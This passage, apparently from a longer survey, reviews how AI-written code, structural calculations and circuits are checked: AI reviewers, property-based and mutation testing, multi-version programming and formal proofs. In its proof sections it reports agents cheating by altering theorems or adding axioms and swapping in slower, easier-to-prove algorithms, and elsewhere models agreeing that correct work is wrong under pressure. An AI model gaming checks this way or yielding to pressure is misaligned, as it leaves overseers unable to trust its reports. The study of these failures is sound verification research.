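Early evidence on pairing people with AI reviewers was encouraging. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues gave some of OpenAI's contractors a draft code review by CriticGPT, which they could edit before submitting. The resulting reviews were more comprehensive than those people wrote alone and contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's own, but they didn't catch more real problems than CriticGPT did by itself. The contractors often deleted its comments but less often added new ones, so they mostly filtered out false alarms. The code was also short, with no other files to consult.

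A controlled experiment the same year was less encouraging. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) asked 29 developers with a median of ten years' programming experience to review small Java or Python programs with planted issues. Some worked alone, some started from a review by GPT-4, and others started from a review that listed every planted issue. The researchers had written this last review but presented it as AI-generated. Each condition had 24 reviews of the same programs.

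| | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Review listing every planted issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues reported, average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found, median | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |

The developers reported more issues with GPT-4's help, but no more of the planted ones. Two other developers rated the planted issues as more severe, on average, than the additional ones GPT-4 had raised. GPT-4's reviews contained 42 percent of the planted issues, and developers who started from those reviews found few others. They mostly commented on the lines GPT-4 had marked, while developers working alone looked in more varied places.

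GPT-4 is now an old model, and a current AI reviewer would have found more of the planted issues. The last column suggests that people would then have reported more of them too. But if people search mainly where the AI has commented, they are still less likely to find the faults it misses, which are the ones the team needs people to find. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after the person has submitted their own.

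That would take time, but the AI reviews in this experiment didn't save any. Even developers who received the complete list took about as long as those who worked alone, because they had to understand each comment and check it against the code. They kept almost all the comments, but every comment on that list was correct, so this is little evidence of whether they would have accepted wrong ones.

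Most of the planted issues were problems such as duplicated code or misleading documentation. Only 22 percent in Java and 36 percent in Python made the program behave wrongly, so the result is weaker evidence about faults than about code quality in general.

### Calculations and drawings

AI reviewers do very well on tidy structural calculations. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models worked solutions for trusses, which are frames of straight bars joined at their ends. Each of these solutions had one error, and the models were asked whether the work was correct. In 163 solutions, the loads' turning effects had the wrong sign, which made the support forces wrong. Another 52 mixed up tension and compression. The models rejected the solution and identified the first wrong step in 90.4 to 100 percent of cases.

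GPT-5.6 Luna found 91.4 percent of the errors in the trusses' support forces, even though it solved only 64.5 percent of the trusses by itself. These errors can be detected because wrong support forces carry through the calculation until the forces at some joint no longer balance. The forces still balance when a beam's ends are wrongly assumed to be fixed, so checking the balance would not reveal that mistake.

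Apostolakis and colleagues call their detection rates an upper bound. Each solution had numbered steps and clear diagrams, and the error was nearly always in the first or second step. In a real calculation, the error may be in any step or in an assumption that the engineer never wrote down.

The models differed more when the work was correct. In another test, a student insisted that a correct solution was wrong and that friends, the professor and the answer key disagreed with it. Gemini 4 Argon rejected 1.6 percent of the correct solutions to problems it had solved itself, and GLM-5.3-Flash rejected 50 percent. The researchers didn't also ask about correct work without this pressure, so the models might have rejected some of these solutions anyway. Still, an engineer who tells an AI reviewer that there must be a mistake should be suspicious if it agrees.

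Drawings are harder for AI reviewers to check. In *AEC-Bench*, Mankodiya, Gallik and colleagues (2026) altered real construction documents and tested four models from OpenAI and Anthropic as reviewers. In one task, some of the notes that point to parts of a drawing carried the wrong text. The models scored close to 100 percent when the text alone revealed the error, but 5 percent when they had to follow the line from the note to the part it described. They had often looked at images of the page, but could not reliably work out what the line pointed to. The task included only ten drawings of the harder kind and two of the easier kind.

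The models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, are also no longer current. GPT-6 Astra, which correctly answered 93 percent of questions about individual bridge and tunnel sheets in November, would probably do better. However, a reviewer has to find errors without a question that indicates what to look for.

Models had mixed results on reviews that needed several documents. They scored between 26 and 55 out of 100 at finding conflicts between drawings and written specifications, and between 50 and 72 with document-reading tools from Nomic, the company behind the benchmark. They did worst at checking submittals, which show what a contractor intends to supply or build, against both the drawings and the specifications. The best score on this task was 23.1, even with Nomic's tools, and the models reported many problems that weren't there. Mankodiya and colleagues note that the task involves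 professional judgement, so some apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements with the answer key.

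## What do stronger tests and independent recalculation catch?

Stronger tests and independent recalculation catch many faults that reviewers miss, but only if the expected answer comes from somewhere other than the design. In one large experiment, language models wrote tests that triggered wrong outputs from about a third of the hardest AI faults. The tests reported only 1 or 2 percent of those faults, mainly because they didn't check for the correct output.

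### When testing is easier than reading

A design is easier to test than to read when the right answer is hard to produce but easy to recognise. Sorting a list takes some care, for example, but anyone can check that the result is in order and has the same items as before. Running the code also means the reviewer doesn't have to imagine what the rest of the system does. The SymPy patch described earlier looked correct when read, but one test with an imaginary coordinate would have shown that it was wrong.

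Testing is harder than reading the design when nobody knows what the output should be, which testers call the *oracle problem*. It also often misses faults that appear only under rare conditions. A reader may see immediately that a second access path to a locked register bypasses the lock, but a test will reveal this only if someone thinks to try that path.

### One function, three methods

This Python function is supposed to sort a list of numbers:

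```python
def quicksort(xs):
    if not xs:
        return []
    pivot, rest = xs[0], xs[1:]
    low  = [x for x in rest if x < pivot]
    high = [x for x in rest if x > pivot]
    return quicksort(low) + [pivot] + quicksort(high)
```

The sorting function takes the first number as the pivot, sorts the smaller and larger numbers separately, and joins the pieces. It turns [3, 1, 2] into [1, 2, 3], and it handles empty lists and negative numbers. But any other number equal to the pivot goes into neither piece, so [2, 2] becomes [2]. Tests that never repeat a number will miss this error.

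*Property-based testing* checks a rule on many generated inputs. The faulty sorting function always obeys the obvious rule, that its output must be in ascending order, because a list can be in order with numbers missing. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) use sorting as their example in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* and point out that the test must also check that the output has the same items as the input. With that rule added, the test fails, and a library such as Hypothesis reduces the failing list to a small one, such as [0, 0].

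The generator matters as much as the rule. If it draws ten numbers between one and a million, only about one list in 22,000 contains a repeat, but about 70 percent of lists do if it draws five numbers between 0 and 9.

*Mutation testing* measures how well the tests catch errors. Software makes many slightly altered copies of the code, called mutants, and runs the tests on each. A mutant "survives" if it passes every test, which means the tests don't distinguish it from the original. Changing `x > pivot` to `x < pivot` makes the [3, 1, 2] example fail, so that mutant doesn't survive. Changing it to `x >= pivot` affects only lists with repeated numbers. That mutant survives, so the tester learns that no test contains a repeated number.

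The surviving mutant is the correct program, but the tester can't tell that from the method. The tester has to add a test for [2, 2] and decide what the function should return. Someone who consults the specification will write [2, 2] and find the fault, but someone who copies the function's output will write [2], and the new test will fail as soon as anyone corrects the code.

*Differential testing* runs two implementations on the same inputs and compares the outputs. Given [2, 2], Python's built-in `sorted` returns [2, 2] and the AI-written quicksort returns [2], so at least one of them is wrong. Nobody has to know the correct output in advance, but somebody still has to work out which implementation is wrong. Wang and colleagues compared AI patches with official fixes and could not decide which was wrong in most of the disagreements they inspected. If the second implementation is another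 AI-written quicksort with the same comparison, both return [2] and the test passes.

### What the three methods find, and at what cost

Naziri and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 write property-based tests for 300 features of ten established programs, including the database PostgreSQL and the compiler GCC. The model read the code and documentation, wrote and ran the tests, and revised any whose failure it considered a false alarm. This cost about $2.20 per feature. The researchers then ran the tests for longer and got 627 distinct failures. They classified a random sample of 30 and judged 9 to be real faults.

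Scaled up, that is about 190 real faults, though the sample is small and the number could be anywhere from 104 to 300. Each real fault cost roughly $3.50 in model fees. Reviewers' time probably costs more, because they have to dismiss two or three false alarms for each real fault. Over the whole study, the researchers reported 136 faults that nobody else had filed. Maintainers have so far confirmed 65 and rejected 3.

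One of the faults was in cronie, which runs jobs on a schedule. For a job due every second day of the week from Sunday, its list of upcoming runs wrongly included midnight on Monday. The model found this fault by writing its own 92-line version of the rules in the manual and comparing the times it produced with cronie's. The study shows that such tests can find faults in mature software, but it did not test AI-written code. It also gives no catch rate, because nobody knows how many faults the programs contain.

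In *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*, Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) had Claude 4 Sonnet write property-based tests, which check general rules, and example-based tests, which check specific cases, for 16 problems with known edge-case faults. They recommend using both.

The best evidence on whether mutation testing catches AI faults comes from benchmarks. *Probe to Generate* (2026) created altered versions, or mutants, of the official fixes for a set of reported bugs, generated tests that could distinguish the mutants from the originals, and ran those tests on patches from ten leading agents. The tests rejected between 21 and 45 previously accepted patches per agent. Most rejections came from tests based on mutants designed by a language model, but tests based on mechanical changes caught 3 to 6 more patches per agent. Like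 SWE-ABS, the method treats the official fix as correct, so some rejected patches may be valid.

Mutation testing is slow because every mutant needs its own test run. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) predicts that mutation testing will be the bottleneck in a thorough test suite, partly because mutants interfere with one another if they share a copy of the code.

Differential testing takes little work when a model can also write the second implementation. *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi, et al., 2025) compared several programs that the same model had written for the same task. On the average task, disagreements between the programs' outputs exposed about two thirds of the incorrect programs without any false alarms. Much of the remaining third presumably went undetected because the model had repeated the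 same mistake across programs.

### Tests from the model that wrote the code

AI agents often write code and its tests together. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) examines what such tests catch. The researchers had five mostly small models write 233,300 short Python programs, half from deliberately vague or incomplete descriptions. They compared the programs with reference solutions, found 73,785 faulty ones and kept 6,066 of the hardest to expose. They then selected suites of model-written tests that each maximized one of three measures: the share of statements run, branches taken or mutants caught.

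A test *triggers* a fault if the faulty program gives a different output from the reference, and *detects* it if the test also fails. Suites selected by statements triggered 33 percent of the faults, those selected by branches 39 percent, and those selected by mutants 32 percent, but all three detected only about 1 to 2 percent. The inputs were often able to expose the fault, but a model that has seen faulty code tends to treat the code's actual behavior as correct.

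These rates apply only to hard faults. A typical faulty program in the full collection gave a wrong output on about a third of the tests. The result for mutation testing is still disappointing because it had done better than the other two measures on human-written code. Hamidi and colleagues suggest that AI mistakes differ from the small slips that mutants imitate.

Hiding the code from the model helped somewhat. The researchers gave a model inputs known to trigger a fault and asked it to work out the expected output from the task description alone. Detection rose by 6.6 percentage points on average, and in the best case from about 1 to 28.6 percent. A real team wouldn't know which inputs trigger a fault, so it should expect a smaller gain.

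A test with the wrong expected output does more harm than a missing test, because it fails when somebody fixes the fault. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) planted faults in new code for three Python libraries, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, and had models write tests for it. Depending on the library, 8.4 to 16.9 percent of the tests treated the faulty behavior as correct, while 2.4 to 4.8 percent revealed the fault. The study then followed 2,480 cases of wrongly accepted faults through later pull requests. A test still accepted the fault at the end in 2,200 cases, and a test had come to detect it in only 7. Most of the other cases dropped out of the study because somebody had rewritten the code.

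Common filters for generated tests can make this worse. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes a tool at Meta that keeps a generated test only if it builds, passes reliably and increases coverage. This filter is sensible for code that already works, but on faulty code it discards the tests that reveal the fault, because those tests fail.

An agent that sees a test fail also has to decide whether to change the test or the code. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined 105 rounds of coding in a code base written entirely by Claude and found 15 errors that Claude had corrected before committing its work. Eight were in the tests, four were in the code, and in the other three Claude had forgotten to update a test. The count excludes any errors that Claude didn't notice.

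Models can write useful tests when told what to look for. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), a model given information about each known bug and its fix wrote tests that caught 20 of 29 real bugs, while the projects' existing tests caught 5. The comparison favors the model, since the people who wrote the existing tests had no such information. A team can also use fixed rules, rather than the model, to create mutants (versions of the code with planted faults), as *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) does.

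### Recalculating a structure

A structural checker can't load a building until it fails, so a second calculation takes the place of a test. The earlier beam spans 8 m, has pinned ends and carries 20 kN per metre. Its correct bending moment is 160 kNm, but a designer who wrongly assumes fixed ends gets 107 kNm. Suppose a different designer gets the supports right but overlooks a 40 kN water tank at midspan. The tank adds *PL*/4 = 40 × 8/4 = 80 kNm, so the moment should be 240 kNm, but the designer reports 160 kNm.

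| Check | Ends wrongly assumed fixed | Tank left out |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Missed: *wL*²/12 also gives kNm | Missed |
| Equilibrium with the designer's loads | Missed: the supports carry 160 kN either way | Missed: 160 kN of load, 160 kN at the supports |
| Equilibrium with loads taken from the drawings | Missed | Caught: 200 kN of load, 160 kN at the supports |
| Second solver, designer's input | Missed: 107 kNm again | Missed: 160 kNm again |
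| Hand estimate from the drawings | Caught: 160 kNm against 107 | Caught: 240 kNm against 160 |

The checks that miss both faults are still worth doing. A units check finds a formula with a missing length factor, or newtons entered as kilonewtons. An equilibrium check finds loads with the wrong sign, and a second solver finds errors in the first program or its settings. But none of these checks tests whether the designer described the structure correctly. The hand estimate is the crudest calculation in the table, but it catches both faults because the checker goes back to the drawings for the supports and loads. If the drawings don't show the tank, the hand estimate will miss it too.

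### A language model tied to a solver

*Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, August 2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes a design and other software checks it. OpenSees calculates the forces and deflections, and a program compares them with limits from Chinese design codes. If the design breaks a limit, the system sends the model the limit and the size of the violation, and the model revises the design. This repeats up to ten times.

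The researchers first tested the solver on ten standard cases. Its results were within 1 percent of the theoretical values for single-span beams and cantilevers, and within 2 or 3 percent of the reference values for continuous beams, trusses and frames. Most of those reference values came from separate models in ANSYS, a commercial analysis program.

They then ran 44 design tasks. With DeepSeek V4 working alone, 56.8 percent of designs complied with the code limits. Giving the model tools or dividing the work among five agents made no difference until the violations were sent back to the model, which raised the rate to 98.6 percent. The average task took about two minutes and cost less than a US cent. About six of the 440 runs failed, all on frames where the layout itself was the problem, and the system flagged every failure.

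The size of the improvement depends on the mix of tasks. Without the feedback, all 20 simply supported beams and cantilevers passed, but only five of nine continuous beams and none of the 15 trusses and frames did. The program that guided the revisions also graded the final designs, so 98.6 percent is the share that satisfied that program. In Jiang and colleagues' building study, most designs that met the limits used as feedback failed a check the feedback hadn't covered.

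The solver can't detect that it is analysing the wrong structure. Before each run, the system checks that the model has nodes, that at least one movement is fixed and that the loads have been applied. A beam with wrongly fixed ends passes these checks. So does a beam whose model leaves out the weight of its water tank, since the system can only apply loads that somebody has described. To catch such mistakes, the system shows a preview of the supports and loads, which the user must confirm. Luo and colleagues replaced the user with scripted default answers in their experiments, so they didn't measure how well the preview works.

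Feedback from a solver can also make it more dangerous to leave out a load. The average minimum safety factor fell from about 10.4 to 6.7 as the system trimmed oversized members, which saves material but leaves less spare strength for the missing load.

### Do separately written programs fail separately?

Comparing two designs to find errors assumes that separate authors are unlikely to make the same mistake. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran all 27 on a million more.

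Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. If their failures were unrelated, the probability of two or more programs failing on the same input would be 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁, where *P*₀ is the chance that none fails and *P*₁ the chance that exactly one does. Using the individual failure rates, the researchers calculated that this should happen about 126 times in a million. Two or more programs actually failed together 1,255 times, including two inputs on which eight failed.

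Some of the shared mistakes were in geometry. Several students checked whether three points lie on a line by measuring the angle between them, and forgot that the angle can be either 0 or 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for this. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and the pair answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

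Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. They gave the same specification to 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Twenty-one programs failed at least once, and in 121 of the 210 possible pairs of these faulty programs, both failed on exactly the same inputs.

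Most of these failures came from one mistake. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, but many programs instead checked the circle that passes through all three. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), that circle has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 can contain them. The mistake appeared in programs from different companies' models and in all three languages.

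Ron and colleagues still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million by combining the programs in threes and taking the majority answer. One very bad program caused more than half of the individual failures, and the other two programs in its group could usually outvote it. The shared mistake was much harder to remove, and the worst groups failed 419 times.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern on 224 programming problems with 12 models, none of them among the strongest. Taking a majority vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88 to 91 percent. That gain was less than half of what independent failures would have given, and it fell to about a quarter when all five programs came from one model. Changing the prompt made little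 difference. No combination of models beat the best single model. Failures overlapped even more on edge cases.

Programs can also share a fault without failing on the same inputs. On one problem, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying error.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose a team has two models write every program and accepts the first model's version whenever the two give the same outputs. Each model gets 20 of 100 programs wrong. They make the same mistake on 8 programs, and on another 24 only one of them is wrong. The team investigates those 24 and accepts the other 76, of which 8, or about 11 percent, are wrong. The comparison misses 8 of the first model's 20 wrong programs, or 40 percent, which is the chance that the second model repeats the first one's mistake.

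Running more inputs can't reduce those 8, because the programs agree on every input. A third model may help, but only if the team investigates every disagreement. A majority vote would select the wrong answer, because two of the three programs give it.

The 40 percent figure can't be taken from a published study because it depends on the models and the task, and it may change as models improve. If models stop making careless mistakes first, a larger proportion of the remaining faults could be shared. However, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could establish independence for software that must almost never fail.

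Agreement between a design and its checks is even weaker evidence of correctness when both come from the same source. *VERI-SURE* (Liu, Zhou and Jiang, 2026) describes a circuit-writing system in which one model turns the description into a "design contract", and other agents derive the circuit, testbench, timing checks and reference logic from it. If the contract puts an output one clock cycle late, the circuit can have the same error and still pass all those checks. The researchers therefore use the formal checks only as debugging hints and accept a circuit only after it passes a trusted testbench.

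Knight and Leveson thought that software developers should look for common faults deliberately, as hardware designers do, instead of relying on chance to make separate versions different. For AI-written code, this can take little effort. Once a team knows that models confuse the circle through three points with the smallest circle that contains them, it can test every program on whether (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 6. Any program that returns "no" has the fault, even if every other program returns the same answer.

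## What does a formal proof settle, and who checks the specification?

A formal proof shows whether a design meets a written specification for every input the specification covers. It can't show whether the specification correctly describes what the design should do, so somebody still has to check that. In October 2026, an AI model proved that about a thousand small programs met specifications that experts had reviewed. In another study that month, models wrote specifications for faulty programs, but produced one that matched the original requirement for only about a quarter of the programs.

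### One input in four billion

Suppose a circuit should return the absolute value of a signed 32-bit number:

```verilog
module abs32(input signed [31:0] x, output signed [31:0] y);
  assign y = (x < 0) ? -x : x;
endmodule
```

Signed 32-bit numbers run from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so the most negative number has no positive counterpart. The circuit returns that number unchanged, so the absolute value it outputs is negative. It handles the other 4,294,967,295 inputs correctly. A million random tests have about a 0.02 percent chance of including the input that fails.

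The engineer states a property, in this case that the output is never negative. The tool combines the circuit and the opposite of that property into one logical formula, and the solver looks for 32 bits that make the formula true. The solver can rule out huge groups of inputs at once instead of trying them one by one. If *x* is zero or positive, the output is *x*, so half of all inputs are safe. If *x* is negative, the circuit flips every bit and adds one. Flipping sets the sign bit to 0, and adding one turns it back to 1 only if a carry runs through all 31 lower bits. For that to happen, those bits must all be 1 after flipping, so they must all be 0 before. Only −2,147,483,648 fits, and the solver returns it as a *counterexample*. If no input had fitted, the search would have proved the property.

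Someone still has to decide what the circuit should do with this input. If the next circuit reads the output as an unsigned number, the 32 bits represent 2,147,483,648, which is correct. If it reads them as a signed number, the designer has to add a bit, cap the result or forbid the input. Whether the same Verilog contains a fault therefore depends on the specification.

### Property checking and equivalence checking

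Most circuits have memory, so their outputs also depend on earlier inputs. Engineers describe the intended behaviour with *assertions*, such as "a grant must follow every request within four clock cycles". In *property checking*, a tool tries to prove an assertion for every state that the circuit can reach after a reset. *Verify the Verifier* (Sanchez Villalobos, Quinn and colleagues, 2026) describes three possible results. The tool may prove the assertion, find a counterexample (a cycle-by-cycle list of inputs that leads to a violation), or run out of time and leave the question undetermined. The time limit in the paper's experiments was 900 seconds.

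Checks on large designs often run out of time because each extra bit of memory can double the number of states. *Bounded model checking* reduces the work by covering only a fixed number of steps. Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* that it examines every possible execution up to that bound but proves nothing beyond it. If a 16-bit counter causes an error when it wraps round after 65,536 cycles, a check of the first 100 cycles will miss it.

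Ghorab and colleagues used *equivalence checking* to compare AI-written modules with the originals. The method suits an AI-written rewrite of a working circuit because nobody has to write assertions. But a new design has no trusted version to compare it with, and if the trusted version has a fault, an equivalent circuit has it too.

One way to check whether two circuits are equivalent is to turn each into a *decision diagram*, a graph that branches on the value of each input bit. If both diagrams take the bits in the same order and contain nothing redundant, the circuits are equivalent exactly when the diagrams match. Müller, Qayyum and colleagues note in *Automation of Polynomial Formal Verification using Large Language Models* that building a diagram can take exponential time even when the finished diagram is small. For some circuits, such as common adders, mathematicians can prove in advance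 that the time stays manageable. The researchers had AI models write machine-checked proofs of such time bounds for three types of adder, and GPT-5 succeeded in nine of ten attempts.

### Machine-checked proofs of programs

A verified program consists of a specification, the code and a proof that the code meets the specification. The specification usually has a *precondition*, which defines the allowed inputs, and a *postcondition*, which defines what must be true of the result. Loops make the proof difficult because they can repeat any number of times. The proof therefore needs an *invariant*, a statement that remains true after every repetition. For a loop that adds up a list, the invariant is that the running total equals the sum of the items added so far.

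In Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, and Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs, the author supplies invariants and other hints, and a solver completes the proof. In Lean, the author supplies a complete proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Anyone can recheck a Lean proof from the file alone.

AI models became much better at writing such proofs during 2026. *VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark of about a thousand programming-contest problems in Rust, tested ten models in the spring. The best scores were 97.5 percent for writing the code, 57.2 percent for writing the specification and 13.8 percent for writing the proof. Only 6.8 percent of attempts to do all three tasks together succeeded.

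By October, proofs were no longer the obstacle. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the code and specifications for 1,007 of these problems, which they had translated into 1,325 Lean theorems. It proved all of them, at a median of 3.4 minutes and $1.20 each. Part of the improvement came from letting the model submit up to 40 times and read Lean's error messages, while the earlier models had one attempt. To separate this effect from improvement in the model itself, the researchers also gave Opus 5.5 the original Verus task on the 50 problems with the longest known proofs. It proved 18 on its first attempt and 49 within ten. It may have seen the published Verus proofs in training, but no Lean proofs of the theorems existed. The researchers work for Asymptotic, which sells this kind of verification, and they say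 they don't yet know how well the result carries over to customers' code, whose specifications have to be written from scratch.

Larger programs are harder to verify. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write both code and proofs for 43 Lean projects based on real software. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting proved 87 percent of the individual specifications but completed only 27 of the projects. It tended to get stuck on groups of specifications that depended on the same invariants, which it had not found. A partly proved project gives much weaker assurance, since a specification may be unproved because the code violates it. The agents had 90 minutes per project, and newer models would presumably complete more.

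A proof also covers only what the specification includes, and most specifications don't include speed. The system *AxDafny* (2026) produced verified programs for 52 of 100 contest problems of medium difficulty. When its developers converted these programs to Python and ran the contest's tests, only 6 passed, while 44 were too slow and 2 used too much memory. The conversion may have caused some of the slowness, but agents also have a reason to prefer slow code. Ye and colleagues found five cases in which an agent had replaced an efficient algorithm with a simpler one that was easier to prove correct.

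An agent can cheat by changing the theorem or adding an axiom that assumes the result. Serbanuta and colleagues accepted a proof only if it left the theorem unchanged, character for character, and used no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. In Ye and colleagues' study, graders rejected GPT-5.5's attempts for cheating on 14 percent of the specifications it failed to prove.

### Proofs of the wrong thing

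Dafny will accept this sorting program:

```dafny
method Sort(xs: seq<int>) returns (ys: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |ys| ==> ys[i] <= ys[j]
{
  ys := [];
}
```

The `ensures` line is the postcondition, which requires that no item in the result be larger than a later one. The program always returns an empty list, which satisfies the condition because it has no items to compare. Like the property-based test for sorting, the specification must also require the result to contain the same elements as the input, for instance with `ensures multiset(ys) == multiset(xs)`.

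The word *multiset* matters because a multiset records how often each value occurs, and a set doesn't. If the specification compared sets, the faulty quicksort discussed earlier, which turns [2, 2] into [2], would satisfy it. A reviewer who remembers to ask for "the same elements" could easily approve a specification that compares sets.

The empty list shows how a property can hold *vacuously*, meaning it is true only because it never applies. In hardware, this usually happens when the condition in an "if" can never occur. Suppose an assertion requires an error flag whenever data arrives at a full buffer, but an engineer has told the tool to assume that data stops arriving before the buffer fills. The tool will prove the assertion even if nobody has connected the flag. To guard against this, Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues counted a proof only if the tool could also find a case where the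 condition occurs. This test detects assertions that never apply, but it can miss assertions that do apply and require too little.

A specification can also be missing. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, used Claude Opus 4.7 to repeat an earlier method for generating verified programs. Dafny accepted 1,625 of 1,640 programs for HumanEval, a set of short coding tasks. But 94.7 percent of the accepted programs had no postcondition, because the example in the method's prompt had none. Dafny checked properties such as whether the programs would finish, but not whether their answers were right. Only 1,270 of the 1,640 programs passed a stricter set of tests, so at least 355 of the accepted programs, or 22 percent, failed.

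The researchers' own system requires every verified component to refer to a separately written specification. Even then, 11.5 percent of the fully verified programs on one Rust benchmark and 14.8 percent on another failed hidden tests. These figures correspond to *q*, the share of accepted designs that are wrong. Weak specifications probably explain some of the failures, but the study does not separate them from errors in translation or in the tests. In the researchers' example of a weak specification, a function should return the largest number in a list, but its postcondition accepts any result of zero or more, so the function can return 0 for [5, 3, 7] and still pass.

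### When AI writes the specification

When models write specifications for faulty code, they can treat what the code does as correct, as they can when writing tests. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested this on 1,403 C programs written by people for programming contests, 903 of which gave wrong answers. Three models received each program and its original task description, without being told whether the program was correct, and wrote a formal specification. A verifier then tried to prove that the program met the specification.

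Each model wrote a specification that matched the requirement for between 24 and 26 percent of the faulty programs. The researchers classified the specifications by running them on test cases. Some of GPT-5.5's were too complex to classify, so its true figure may be higher. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning mode, which probably lowered the results.

The more dangerous outcome is a proof that a faulty program is correct. With GPT-5.5's specifications, this happened for 33 of the 903 faulty programs. In 27 of these, the specification copied the program's mistake, and in the other 6 it was too weak to expose the mistake.

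GPT-5.5's specifications led to a successful proof for only 25 percent of the 500 correct programs. If a failed proof counts as flagging a fault, the process has a miss rate of 3.7 percent and a false alarm rate of 75 percent. A successful proof is strong evidence that a program is correct, because it multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.037 / 0.25, or about one seventh. A failed proof multiplies those odds by only about 1.3, because most correct programs fail too.

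Developers could raise the number of successful proofs by hiding the requirement from the model. When GPT-5.5 wrote specifications from the code alone, they led to proofs for 37 percent of the correct programs, since it is easier to prove that code does what it already does than that it meets a requirement. This is a reason to distrust any tool whose vendor reports only how often its proofs succeed.

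### Assertions for hardware

AI-written hardware assertions are often true but too weak to catch faults. In *AssertLLM2*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave six models the specifications of 83 real designs. On average, GPT-5.2 wrote 30 usable assertions per design, and a formal verification tool proved 22 of them on the correct circuit. They then tested the proven assertions on copies of each circuit, each with one planted fault. GPT-5.2's assertions caught 10 percent of these faults, and those of the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, caught 12 percent. Merging three runs raised the best result to 18.5 percent. Many assertions check only shallow properties, such as whether two connected signals have the same width.

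These models are no longer current, but a newer one had similar trouble when it worked from documentation. Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues planted faults in four blocks of OpenTitan, the open-source security chip, and kept 68 that passed every functional test they ran. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote assertions from the documentation and a list of signals, and these caught 11 of the 68. The researchers then gave the model recordings of the signals during the passing tests and asked what contradicted the documentation. Assertions based on its answers and an excerpt of the circuit code caught 41. Some of the other 27 faults may not have violated any documented requirement.

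The second method produced 167 assertions that reached the proof tool. Of these, 71 caught a planted fault and held on the original circuit, while 86 failed on the original circuit as well. Most of the 86 accurately stated what the documentation required, but the original circuit did something else. For example, according to the documentation for OpenTitan's pattern generator, disabling a channel returns its outputs to their inactive levels. In the circuit, a channel disabled halfway through a pattern stays active. A solver can show that the circuit and its documentation disagree, but an engineer has to decide which one is wrong.

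The researchers could discard the 86 automatically because they had the original circuit. A team checking a new design has no such reference, so its engineers would have to investigate each failure themselves.

### How well do people spot a wrong specification?

The most direct evidence suggests that people are poor at checking specifications, even if they know the notation. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people to judge whether specifications would keep a player safe and let it complete its task in a simulated game of capture the flag. The specifications used signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions that must hold over time. Participants were right 45 percent of the time on average, and they did worse on invalid specifications because they tended to accept what they were shown. Those who knew formal methods were especially prone to overconfidence.

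An expert with more time can do much better. For *AuXSpec* (2026), a benchmark in Lean, one developer reviewed all 300 test problems without AI help. The developer found 12 errors in the specifications, and attempts to prove theorems about the problems revealed 5, for a total of 14 distinct errors. It is unknown how many errors both methods missed. In nine cases, a proof had succeeded before the reviewer noticed the error, because it only showed that two versions of the same wrong condition agreed.

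Proof attempts are better at finding specifications that no program could satisfy. Ye and colleagues let agents submit proofs that a specification was impossible to satisfy. These proofs exposed several errors that manual review had missed. They note that this method cannot show that a specification is complete or means what its author intended.

Reviewers can also test a specification by running it on answers known to be right or wrong. The ordered-list specification would accept [] as the result of sorting [3, 1, 2], which shows that it is missing a requirement. Serbanuta and colleagues validated 658 of their 1,007 translated specifications this way. Vempaty and colleagues applied a similar check, along with several others, to 1,316 programs that had already passed verification and ordinary tests, and only 41 percent passed. If a team reuses a specification that fails such checks, it could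 approve a faulty next version of the program.

### Is a specification easier to read than a design?

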